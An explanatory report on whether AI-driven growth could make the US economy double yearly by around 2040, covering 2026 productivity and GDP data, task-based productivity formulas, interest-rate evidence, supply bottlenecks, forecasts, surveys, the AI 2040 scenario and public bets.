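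Even cyanobacteria cannot keep up their fastest pace, because they soon run out of nutrients. If one cell's descendants kept doubling every 12 hours, they would outweigh the Earth in less than ten weeks. Shulman himself describes most of the ocean as effectively a desert, because nutrients sink out of the sunlit water. After more than three billion years of evolution, all the plants and other organisms that live on sunlight capture only a few times as much energy as people use.

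Nanotechnology might combine the speed of a cell with the abilities of a factory. Binder argues that it would still have to store electricity overnight and carry it over long distances, which would keep the doubling time for energy at a few weeks. If tiny machines could do everything on the spot, he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days. Nobody has yet built a machine of any size that can make a complete copy of itself from raw materials.

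## What productivity, investment and interest rates show so far

US growth in 2026 has been strong but well within its historical range. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, but the previous three quarters were weaker, so growth over the four quarters together was only about 2.2 percent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that labour productivity also jumped in the third quarter, growing at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020, with no increase in hours worked. The table converts these rates and some longer averages to doubling times.

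| US measure | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP, third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Real GDP, year to third quarter | about 2.2% | 32 years |
| Output per hour, third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| Output per hour, year to third quarter | 2.4% | 29 years |
| Output per hour, since late 2019 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| Output per hour, 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% | 47 years |
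| Output per hour, since 1947 | 2.2% | 32 years |

Figures for a single quarter are unreliable. The bureau first estimated third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6 percent and later revised it to 4.9. Average growth since late 2019 is a better guide. It is clearly higher than in the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average since 1947. AI cannot explain the whole improvement, because the period began three years before the release of ChatGPT.

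Factories have done much worse than the rest of the economy. Since late 2019, manufacturing output has grown by only 0.1 percent a year and output per hour by 0.3 percent. Binder's fast doubling times depend on machinery, metals and other heavy industry, which show no sign of accelerating yet.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP in two ways. The data centres and software that companies build for it count as output themselves, and people can use AI to produce more of other goods and services.

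Estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US economic growth in 2025 range from nearly all of it to almost none. The Richmond Fed attributes almost 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of the year to AI investment. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put its effect on 2025 growth at "basically, zero", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by basically zero in 2025*.

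Imports probably explain much of the gap. If an American company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, US investment rises by $30,000. But imports rise by the same amount, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. The purchase therefore raises Taiwan's GDP but not US GDP.

Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen tried to allow for this in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026). They added up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers to growth, then adjusted for trade in computers and parts. Their estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 0.73 percentage points, about a third of that quarter's growth, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). The true share may be smaller, since the categories also include ordinary office computers and power lines unrelated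 to AI.

Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth in the third quarter as imports of computers and chips subtracted. That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which has to happen in the United States.

AI spending has also affected GDP indirectly. Dean Baker, an economist who expects the AI boom to end badly, argues that rising share prices have encouraged people to spend more (Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). If so, some of the growth in consumer spending could disappear in a stock market crash.

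The second effect, from using AI, is much harder to find in the statistics. Rubinton and Patro (2026) report in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* that 37 percent of US workers used generative AI in August 2025. About 18 percent of firms used it in late 2025, and larger firms were more likely to. But Soto and colleagues note that many firms that have adopted AI still use it very little. Productivity has grown faster in industries with a lot of office work than in construction or transport, but this was also true before these tools existed.

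Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations was 18.7 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. The BLS figures do not show how much of the increase came from using AI, how much from selling equipment to AI companies and how much from raising prices.

Some gains may also go unmeasured. Statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. Suppose AI lets a law firm draft twice as many contracts at half the price each. Its revenue stays the same, and so does its measured output unless the price index reflects the lower price.

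### From time saved on tasks to the whole economy

Economists can estimate the gain from using AI before it appears in GDP. In 1978 Charles Hulten showed that a small cost reduction in one activity raises total productivity by the size of the reduction times that activity's share of GDP. If an activity accounts for 2 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, total productivity rises by 0.2 percent.

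In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT applied this idea to AI with the formula

gain in total factor productivity = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving × labour share

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could help with, and the profitable share is the fraction of those tasks where using AI is worth the expense. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got a gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists their inputs side by side.

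| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

Each input differs by at most a factor of three, but multiplying the inputs compounds the differences. The first two account for most of the gap. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, AI would shorten the doubling time from 35 years to 34 under Acemoglu's estimate, and to 26 under Aghion and Bunel's.

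Two of Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. He took the share of tasks worth automating from a study of computer vision based on the prices of the time, and computing has become much cheaper since. For the cost saving, he averaged the results of two early experiments, in which AI saved 14 percent on customer support and 40 percent on writing.

More recent measurements come from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of the work people do, and that people actually used it for about a tenth of that. Where they used it, it raised productivity by roughly 35 to 57 percent, or 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms. With labour at 60 percent of costs, the lower estimate is

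0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.25 percent

and the higher one is 0.38 percent. Between two fifths and three fifths of Acemoglu's ten-year gain has therefore already arrived, in about two years. That is still only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, much less than data centres and software added in the first quarter. The 14 percent is a cautious figure, since it comes from late 2025 and counts work where AI only assists at half weight.

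At the other extreme, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates the gain over the next decade at about 20 percent. It extrapolates experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers to an average productivity boost of 175 percent on affected tasks. But it appears to use that 175 percent in a formula that requires the share of time saved on each task. A worker who gets 175 percent more done in an hour saves 64 percent of the time on each task, so correcting this would reduce the gain to about 7 percent, close to Aghion and Bunel's figure.

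The formula is a poor tool for judging whether output could double every year, because it assumes small changes and leaves out the extra machines that people would build. Even if AI did all human work for free, the first three inputs would each be 100 percent and the gain would equal the labour share, a little under 60 percent. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, productivity is 13 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, but GDP is 32 percent higher, largely because machines take over more of the work and firms invest in more of them.

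### Nordhaus's tests

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus published a set of tests for early signs of explosive growth. If computers and software can easily replace other inputs, growth should eventually explode, and several changes should appear well before it does. Capital should earn a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a rising share of capital. Consumers should spend more of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest, and productivity growth should speed up. Most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that an explosion was not near.

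Nordhaus's data ended before the current AI boom, and the 2026 figures are more mixed. Labour's share of nonfarm business output fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Approaching explosive growth should lower labour's share, but so would high profit margins, and the share had been falling for years before AI could have had much effect. Productivity growth has risen only to its long-run average.

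Computers are hard to judge by the tests. Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share of business income fell between 2000 and the early 2020s, which counts against an explosion. Investment in information processing equipment, however, is now growing very fast, at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the first estimate for the third quarter (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*), which would double it in just over two years. If computers were getting cheaper, a growing share of spending on them would be good evidence that they can replace other inputs. But their prices are rising, so buyers may be spending more simply because they cannot do without them.

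### What interest rates imply

Investors' expectations could reveal an acceleration before it begins. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. Rearranging Korinek and Suh's growth formula gives the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + ηg

With the paper's values for impatience (ρ, 4 percent) and for people's reluctance to postpone consumption (η, 2), the formula gives a real interest rate of 40 percent when growth is 18 percent a year. When growth is 2 percent, it gives 8 percent, well above what governments actually pay, so the formula is more useful for estimating changes in rates than their level.

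In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued from low long-term interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

Rates have risen since, and Baker reports that the yield on ten-year US government bonds went up by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026. Most economists, according to Baker, attribute the rise mainly to AI spending. Baker is not sure they are right, because investors may instead expect the Federal Reserve to keep short-term rates higher. Inflation is another possible cause, because lenders want compensation for rising prices. Consumer prices rose by 3.8 percent in the year to October (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

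Even if the whole rise in interest rates came from expectations of faster growth, the extra growth expected would be small. With η at 2, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates corresponds to half a percentage point of extra growth a year.

However, rates might rise only slightly even if investors saw a real chance of enormous growth. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that everyone will be so rich in ten years that the repayment of a ten-year bond will hardly matter to them. The bond is then worth about 10 percent less today, which adds about one percentage point to its annual yield. A 50 percent chance would add about seven points. For a 30-year bond, a 10 percent chance would add only a third of a point. Rates are therefore evidence against the idea that most investors expect explosive growth within a decade, but they provide little evidence about whether investors see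 a 10 percent chance of it.

The link between growth and interest rates could also be much weaker than the formula implies. People who fear losing their jobs to AI might save more, which would push rates down. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 15 percent in 2030, but the annual return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, because they assume savers readily supply more capital when returns improve. Korinek and Suh's formula would give more than 30 percent for the same growth. Anton Korinek is an author of both papers, so the difference comes from their assumptions about saving, which economists have not settled.

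Investors may be wrong. Few have studied what would happen if machines could do all human work, and those who have might have to wait many years to profit, even if they are right.

### Shortages that have already appeared

AI investment is already running into supply limits, even though the whole economy is growing by only 2 to 4 percent a year. Prices for computers and related equipment, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. Memory chips are one bottleneck, and two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70 percent of the most common kind. Advanced chip packaging, which joins processors to memory, has been another. Data centres can also wait years for a grid connection or for transformers and other power equipment.

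Some data-centre construction has displaced other building. Baker describes businesses that cannot find construction workers and notes that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. When data centres take workers from other projects, the lost work on those projects offsets part of what the data centres add to total output.

These shortages are weak evidence about an economy in which machines do all the work. Robots could relieve a shortage of builders, and high prices give suppliers a reason to expand. Waiting times are a bigger concern, because a delay of the same length holds back more output when the economy is growing faster.

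### How a late acceleration would look now

The three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues reach growth rates of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent in 2030. Through mid-2026, however, they differ by no more than a few tenths of a percent of GDP, and almost all the divergence comes after 2027. An ordinary data revision can be about as large as the early gap between the slowest and fastest scenarios. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's upward revision of third-quarter growth, for example, changed that quarter's GDP by about 0.2 percent.

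An expansion led by robots could go unnoticed for longer. If an automated sector started at a thousandth of GDP and doubled every year, it would add about 0.1 percentage points to growth in its first year and 0.75 in its fourth. Economists could easily mistake that fourth-year gain for a good year. In its seventh year, the sector would add more than 5 points.

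## Forecasts, surveys and bets on yearly doubling by around 2040

An economy on its way to doubling in 2040 could look ordinary for several more years. If US growth rose from 2 percent in 2026 to 100 percent in 2040, increasing by the same proportion every year, the growth rate would double about every two and a half years.

| Year | Growth | Doubling time at that rate | Output compared with 2026 |
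|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2% | 35 years | 1 |
| 2028 | 3.5% | 20 years | 1.06 times |
| 2030 | 6.1% | 12 years | 1.2 times |
| 2032 | 10.7% | 6.8 years | 1.4 times |
| 2034 | 18.7% | 4.0 years | 1.9 times |
| 2036 | 33% | 2.4 years | 3.2 times |
| 2038 | 57% | 18 months | 7.1 times |
| 2040 | 100% | 1 year | 25 times |

Growth in 2029 would be 4.6 percent, close to the 4.7 percent that Korinek and colleagues give for the best year of the 1990s dot-com boom. By 2032 it would be faster than in any year since the Second World War. Nearly all the extra output would come at the end. The economy would be only 2.4 times its 2026 size in 2035, and half of its 2040 size would be added in the final year. If the world economy followed a similar path from its present 3 percent growth, it would end up about 33 times its starting size.

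Growth could stay near 2 percent until machines can do nearly all industrial work, and then climb steeply. Binder estimates that the first doubling of output after that point would take four to five years, so yearly doubling by around 2040 would require machines to reach it by about 2035.

Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Adding Binder's four to five years puts the first doubling in 2044 or 2045. Erdil co-wrote two of the studies in which full automation produces explosive growth, so he doesn't object to such speeds in general. A median of 2040 also leaves a fair chance of full automation by 2035.

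Erdil's opponent in the debate, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects AI to start outperforming the best people in every field (superintelligence) in 2027. That would leave about eight years to design the robots and build enough of them. The two are closer than their dates suggest, since Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives a chance above 50 percent.

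### Who predicts growth this fast

Most of the prominent people who predict growth anywhere near this speed work or used to work in the AI industry, and few are economists. Moll and Imas, economists who disagree with them, collected several of their statements. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year, which would double output every five to seven years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". At 30 percent, output doubles in just over two and a half years.

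In a 2026 post endorsed by Elon Musk, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to start "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s". Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, which would make the economy 1,024 times as large after a decade. But Douglas's words also fit much slower growth, since two doublings in a decade require about 15 percent a year and three require 23 percent. Even 15 percent a year for a decade would be well above the growth rates of Japan and China in their fastest decades.

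Musk's own forecast is more definite. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) quotes him as expecting double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and adding that "triple-digit is possible within ~5 years". Triple-digit growth would mean the economy at least doubles each year, and his five years would end in about 2031. On the smooth path to 2040, growth in 2031 would be only 8 percent.

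The deadline for the first half of Musk's forecast is around the middle of 2027. To meet it, growth would have to more than quadruple within months from its recent pace of about 2.2 percent a year. The foundation fitted a standard textbook model to quarterly growth from late 2020 to 2025 and used it to predict the next two years. Even a single quarter of growth at a 10 percent annual rate would fall well outside the model's 99 percent prediction range. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon predicted growth of a little over 5 percent for 2027, which would fall inside that range. Because the model doesn't account for AI, it can't show that Musk is wrong, only which results would be surprising if nothing had changed.

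The same post describes an older forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books influenced Musk and Amodei. In 2001 he argued that improving technology would let the US economy grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. Computers kept improving very quickly between 2002 and 2024, but growth exceeded that rate only in 2004 and 2021, and 2021 was a rebound from the pandemic recession. Kurzweil later replied that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital services. That may be true, but if the benefits of AI are equally hard to measure, they will not make GDP double.

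Some economists have published very high growth figures too. Cunningham lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, published between March 2023 and September 2025. The two highest are Epoch AI's 30 percent and Korinek and Suh's 18 percent. The other twelve are below 3 percentage points, and the lowest is Acemoglu's, at 0.07.

The low and high estimates differ largely because they were made to answer different questions. Most of the low ones are based on what current AI can do and how quickly firms are likely to adopt it. Korinek and Suh calculate what would happen if machines could do all human work by an assumed date, and Epoch AI's model assumes a planner who invests far more than any real investor would. Neither high figure is a prediction that such growth will happen by 2040.

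### The AI 2040 scenario

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives the most detailed account of an economy that doubles about once a year in the 2030s. In this scenario, which Kokotajlo and five colleagues published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Despite the delay, real GDP grows by about 50 percent in 2032, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). AI systems and robots do about 20 percent of all work that year, measured by economic value, and about 85 percent by 2035. According to a footnote that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement, world GDP grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s and would grow even more if governments did not limit AI and robot production.

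A 200-fold rise in ten years means average growth of 70 percent a year, or a doubling every 16 months. If growth is no higher than 50 percent in each of the first three years, it must average at least 79 percent over the remaining seven, or a doubling every 14 months or less.

In the scenario, every American adult also receives a dividend funded by fees on computing power and robots. According to Hamamoto, it starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches about $1 million by 2035, adjusted for inflation. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so the 2035 dividend would cost about $260 trillion, more than eight times the country's current GDP. On the smooth path to yearly doubling in 2040, the whole economy would be only 2.4 times its current size in 2035.

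The AI Futures Project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction" and gives it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a future in which America makes only good choices while every other country behaves as it normally would.

According to Hamamoto, the authors recommend that governments adopt the plan, but the growth figures are a prediction of what would happen if governments did, rather than wishful thinking. They think the most likely alternative is an unrestrained race to build superintelligence, and give it a 25 to 50 percent chance. They are unsure of the exact growth figures, which come from their own economic model, and are confident only that AI will transform the economy.

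James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic policy, writes in *Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis, 2026) that even for someone who accepts the technological argument, the economic one "isn't great". He therefore doubts the policy recommendations that rest on it.

The timing of the growth is a good reason to share his doubts. Binder counts his four to five years from the point when machines can do almost everything. In *AI 2040*, output is already growing by 50 percent a year while people still do four fifths of the work. Mines, power stations and robot factories would have to expand much faster than Binder thinks likely while still depending on human workers.

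### What economists and other forecasters expect

Surveys give far lower numbers. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public. The economists included Nobel laureates as well as specialists in AI and technological change.

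The survey described several scenarios for AI progress and asked economists how likely each was to match the world in 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do programming tasks that would take a person five days, and robots can find their way around a home and do simple jobs. In the rapid scenario, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. On average, the economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the rapid one 14 percent.

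They nevertheless expected the economy to grow at close to its usual pace. In a working paper of the same name, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report that the median forecast in every group, including employees of AI companies, was growth of 2.5 percent a year, which doubles output in 28 years. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2 percent over the medium term.

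Respondents also forecast growth assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The median economist's answer for 2050 was 3.5 percent, which doubles output in 20 years. Karger and colleagues put the figure for experts at around 4 percent, which doubles it in 18. The last decade in which US growth averaged more than 3.5 percent a year was 1992 to 2001. The economists gave an 80 percent chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1 and 7 percent. Even at 7 percent, output would take ten years to double.

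They reasoned that firms would adopt AI slowly and unevenly, and that power stations, data centres and robot factories would take years to build. Some pointed to ageing populations, trade wars and falling immigration. Several noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

Slow adoption explains low growth in 2030 much better than low growth in 2050. If robots could do nearly every industrial task better than people in 2030, firms would have had 20 years to buy them by 2050. Growth of 3.5 percent in 2050 would be hard to explain by delays alone, but it would be plausible if people spent most of their money on human services and land, or if governments kept machines out of many jobs. Some economists also reasoned that GDP would be lower if AI led many people to stop working, which is true only if machines cannot replace those workers.

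The respondents answered before most of the advances of 2026, including OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, so they might now think rapid progress is more likely. But even if the median economist became certain of the rapid scenario, their growth forecast would rise by only about one percentage point.

A minority expected much higher growth. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to predict major scientific breakthroughs before 2030. A few doubted that US GDP would be a meaningful measure in such a world, and wondered whether statisticians would count production in space or whether the United States would still exist.

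Some economists have since made slightly higher forecasts. Moll and Imas's baseline is growth of 4 to 5 percent a year. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Gad Levanon, a labour economist, expects 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession. At the top of each range, output would double in 14 years under Moll and Imas's forecast and 18 years under Levanon's.

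### Three scenarios for 2030

For Anthropic's research institute, Korinek and colleagues made assumptions about AI and calculated the growth that would follow by 2030, rather than asking people for forecasts. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects in 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 120% |
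| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Growth rate in 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Doubling time | 29 years | 13 years | 4.5 years |

The share of tasks in the first row is the product of two assumptions, how much work AI could usefully affect and how often people use it for that work. The extreme scenario assumes that AI could affect half of all work and that people use it for that work 60 percent of the time.

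If growth rose smoothly towards yearly doubling in 2040, it would be about 6 percent in 2030, only slightly more than in the substantial scenario. Growth of 5 or 6 percent in 2030 would therefore be compatible with the forecast of yearly doubling, but equally compatible with an economy about to level off. The extreme scenario is more than three years ahead of this path.

The scenarios may understate what AI could do, because they leave out rapid progress in robotics and some of the ways automated research could speed up further research. In all three, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they have not modelled robots. On the other hand, the extreme scenario assumes that firms can add capital fairly easily. If capital is much harder to add, GDP in 2030 is 21 percent higher than without AI, instead of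 32 percent.

The same paper includes an August 2026 survey of 10,980 American adults. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do eight tasks, how much people would use it, and how much time it would save. The tasks ranged from writing routine business emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Respondents weren't asked about GDP. Korinek and colleagues instead calculated growth by running each person's answers through their model. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, a doubling time of 13 years.

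In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, members of the public forecast growth directly, and their median was 2.5 percent. Some of the gap between the two surveys may reflect their different samples or the progress AI made in the months between them, but much of it probably comes from the difference in method. People can expect AI to do most office tasks by 2030 and still expect normal growth, because they have no reason to work out what the first belief implies for the second. The model calculates that implication, but its result is reliable only if its assumptions are.

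### Bets on fast growth

Bets are useful because they force people to say exactly what they expect and by when. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill's side wins only if US real GDP per person rises by 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. At that rate, output per person would double in about five years.

The bet is three separate wagers, each at four-to-one odds. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. If growth reaches 15 percent, the bet ends at once. If the first figures show growth between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, everyone waits for the Bureau of Economic Analysis's third estimate, which is sensible because the bureau's first estimates can change a lot.

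At these odds, each side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent, so MacAskill's side presumably thinks it is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower. But a dollar may be worth less to the winners if AI has made everyone rich. If MacAskill's side valued each dollar of winnings half as much as a dollar today, it would need a chance of at least one in three to break even. Moll has agreed to pay anything MacAskill wins to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, where the money could be worth more or less than it is now.

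*A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll. EconoTimes reports that, according to the economist Arnold Kling in November, Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000. Kling also named the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's, neither of whom appears in the August terms. Hanson could take Moll's side even though he has predicted an economy that doubles in a month or less, because he predicted it only within the next century or so.

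The bet will be a fairly good test of whether yearly doubling by 2040 is on schedule. On the smooth path, growth in 2033 is about 14 percent, so either side could win. If growth is still only 3 or 4 percent in 2033, the growth rate would have to double about every year and a half to reach 100 percent by 2040. A sudden takeoff after 2033 would still be possible but would leave very little time to build the necessary factories.

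AI researcher Matthew Barnett made an earlier bet, described in *Explosive Growth Bet* on the blog Bet On It. He wins if, before 2043, gross world product or world energy consumption rises at least 30 percent above its previous yearly peak. His opponent, Ted Sanders, then pays him the value of shares that cost $4,000 in July 2023. Otherwise Barnett pays Sanders the value of shares that cost $1,000 that month. Bryan Caplan, the economist who writes the blog, agreed to a similar bet.

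These terms have two advantages over a bet on GDP in dollars. Energy use would reveal a boom in heavy industry even if GDP statistics missed much of it, and the stakes would grow if AI made companies far more valuable. At odds of four to one, Barnett also needs at least a 20 percent chance of winning to break even. Neither bet is about an economy that doubles every year, and growth of 30 percent would take 2.6 years to double output.

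### Why economists and AI researchers disagree

Cunningham's chart of growth forecasts divides forecasters into "AI insiders" and "economists and institutionalists", and the insiders' forecasts are far higher. The simplest explanation, that AI researchers expect much better AI than economists do, fits the survey results badly. Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined chance of 61 percent, and AI experts gave them 62 percent.

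Karger and colleagues also calculated that more of the disagreement among experts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from different beliefs about the pace of AI progress. Moll and Imas, for example, expect both an explosion in AI capabilities and single-digit growth.

Economists and AI-company employees also disagree less than they appear to. In the survey, the median member of each group forecast 2.5 percent growth. People who expect 30 or 100 percent growth are more likely to write essays about it than colleagues who expect 2.5 percent, so public forecasts make the AI industry look more united than it is. However, the survey was small and asked mainly about 2030 and 2050, so it could have missed people who expect explosive growth in between.

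Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that the arguments on both sides are weak. The writer, who took the sceptical side against Besiroglu in 2023, has debated explosive growth for years and seen almost nobody change their mind. Economic models do not help much, because the same model can produce ordinary or explosive growth depending on its assumptions. People therefore rely on their existing beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has little to do with AI.

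The best evidence for this view is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The institute asked 89 people with excellent forecasting records and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The median forecaster said 5 percent, and the median AI expert said 25 percent. The two groups then read each other's arguments and could win prizes for good explanations and for correctly predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards the forecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent, while the experts' had not changed.

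The institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise each other's arguments to the other side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either, so misunderstanding cannot be the main reason they disagree.

Weak evidence leaves people far apart if they started with different estimates. Suppose one person gives explosive growth a 5 percent chance and another gives it 25 percent. Both then learn something that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as it is if it isn't. The first should go up to about 10 percent and the second to 40 percent, which widens the gap between them. If the evidence were a hundred times as likely under explosive growth, they would end up at 84 and 97 percent, and for most purposes they would agree.

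Asterisk's explanation is compatible with the survey's findings, because two people can expect equally capable AI in 2030 and still disagree about its effect on the economy. An economist who has studied electricity and computers knows that major technologies have taken decades to spread and have never raised US growth for long, while someone who works at an AI company has watched AI take over much of their own job in two years.

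Moll and Imas suspect that some people in AI extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy. They also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth models. Extrapolation is probably the most important of the three, since software is one of the easiest industries to automate and only a small part of the economy. But economists also extrapolate, and their data come entirely from economies that needed human workers. Those data are least informative about an economy that can run without them.

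Strong evidence that the economy is heading toward yearly doubling would have to come from outside software. If factories with almost no workers began doubling their output of robots every year, most economists would probably raise their forecasts well before GDP changed much. A year of 10 percent growth in US GDP, outside a recovery from a recession or a war, would be even stronger evidence. If growth rose smoothly to yearly doubling in 2040, the first such year would be 2032.
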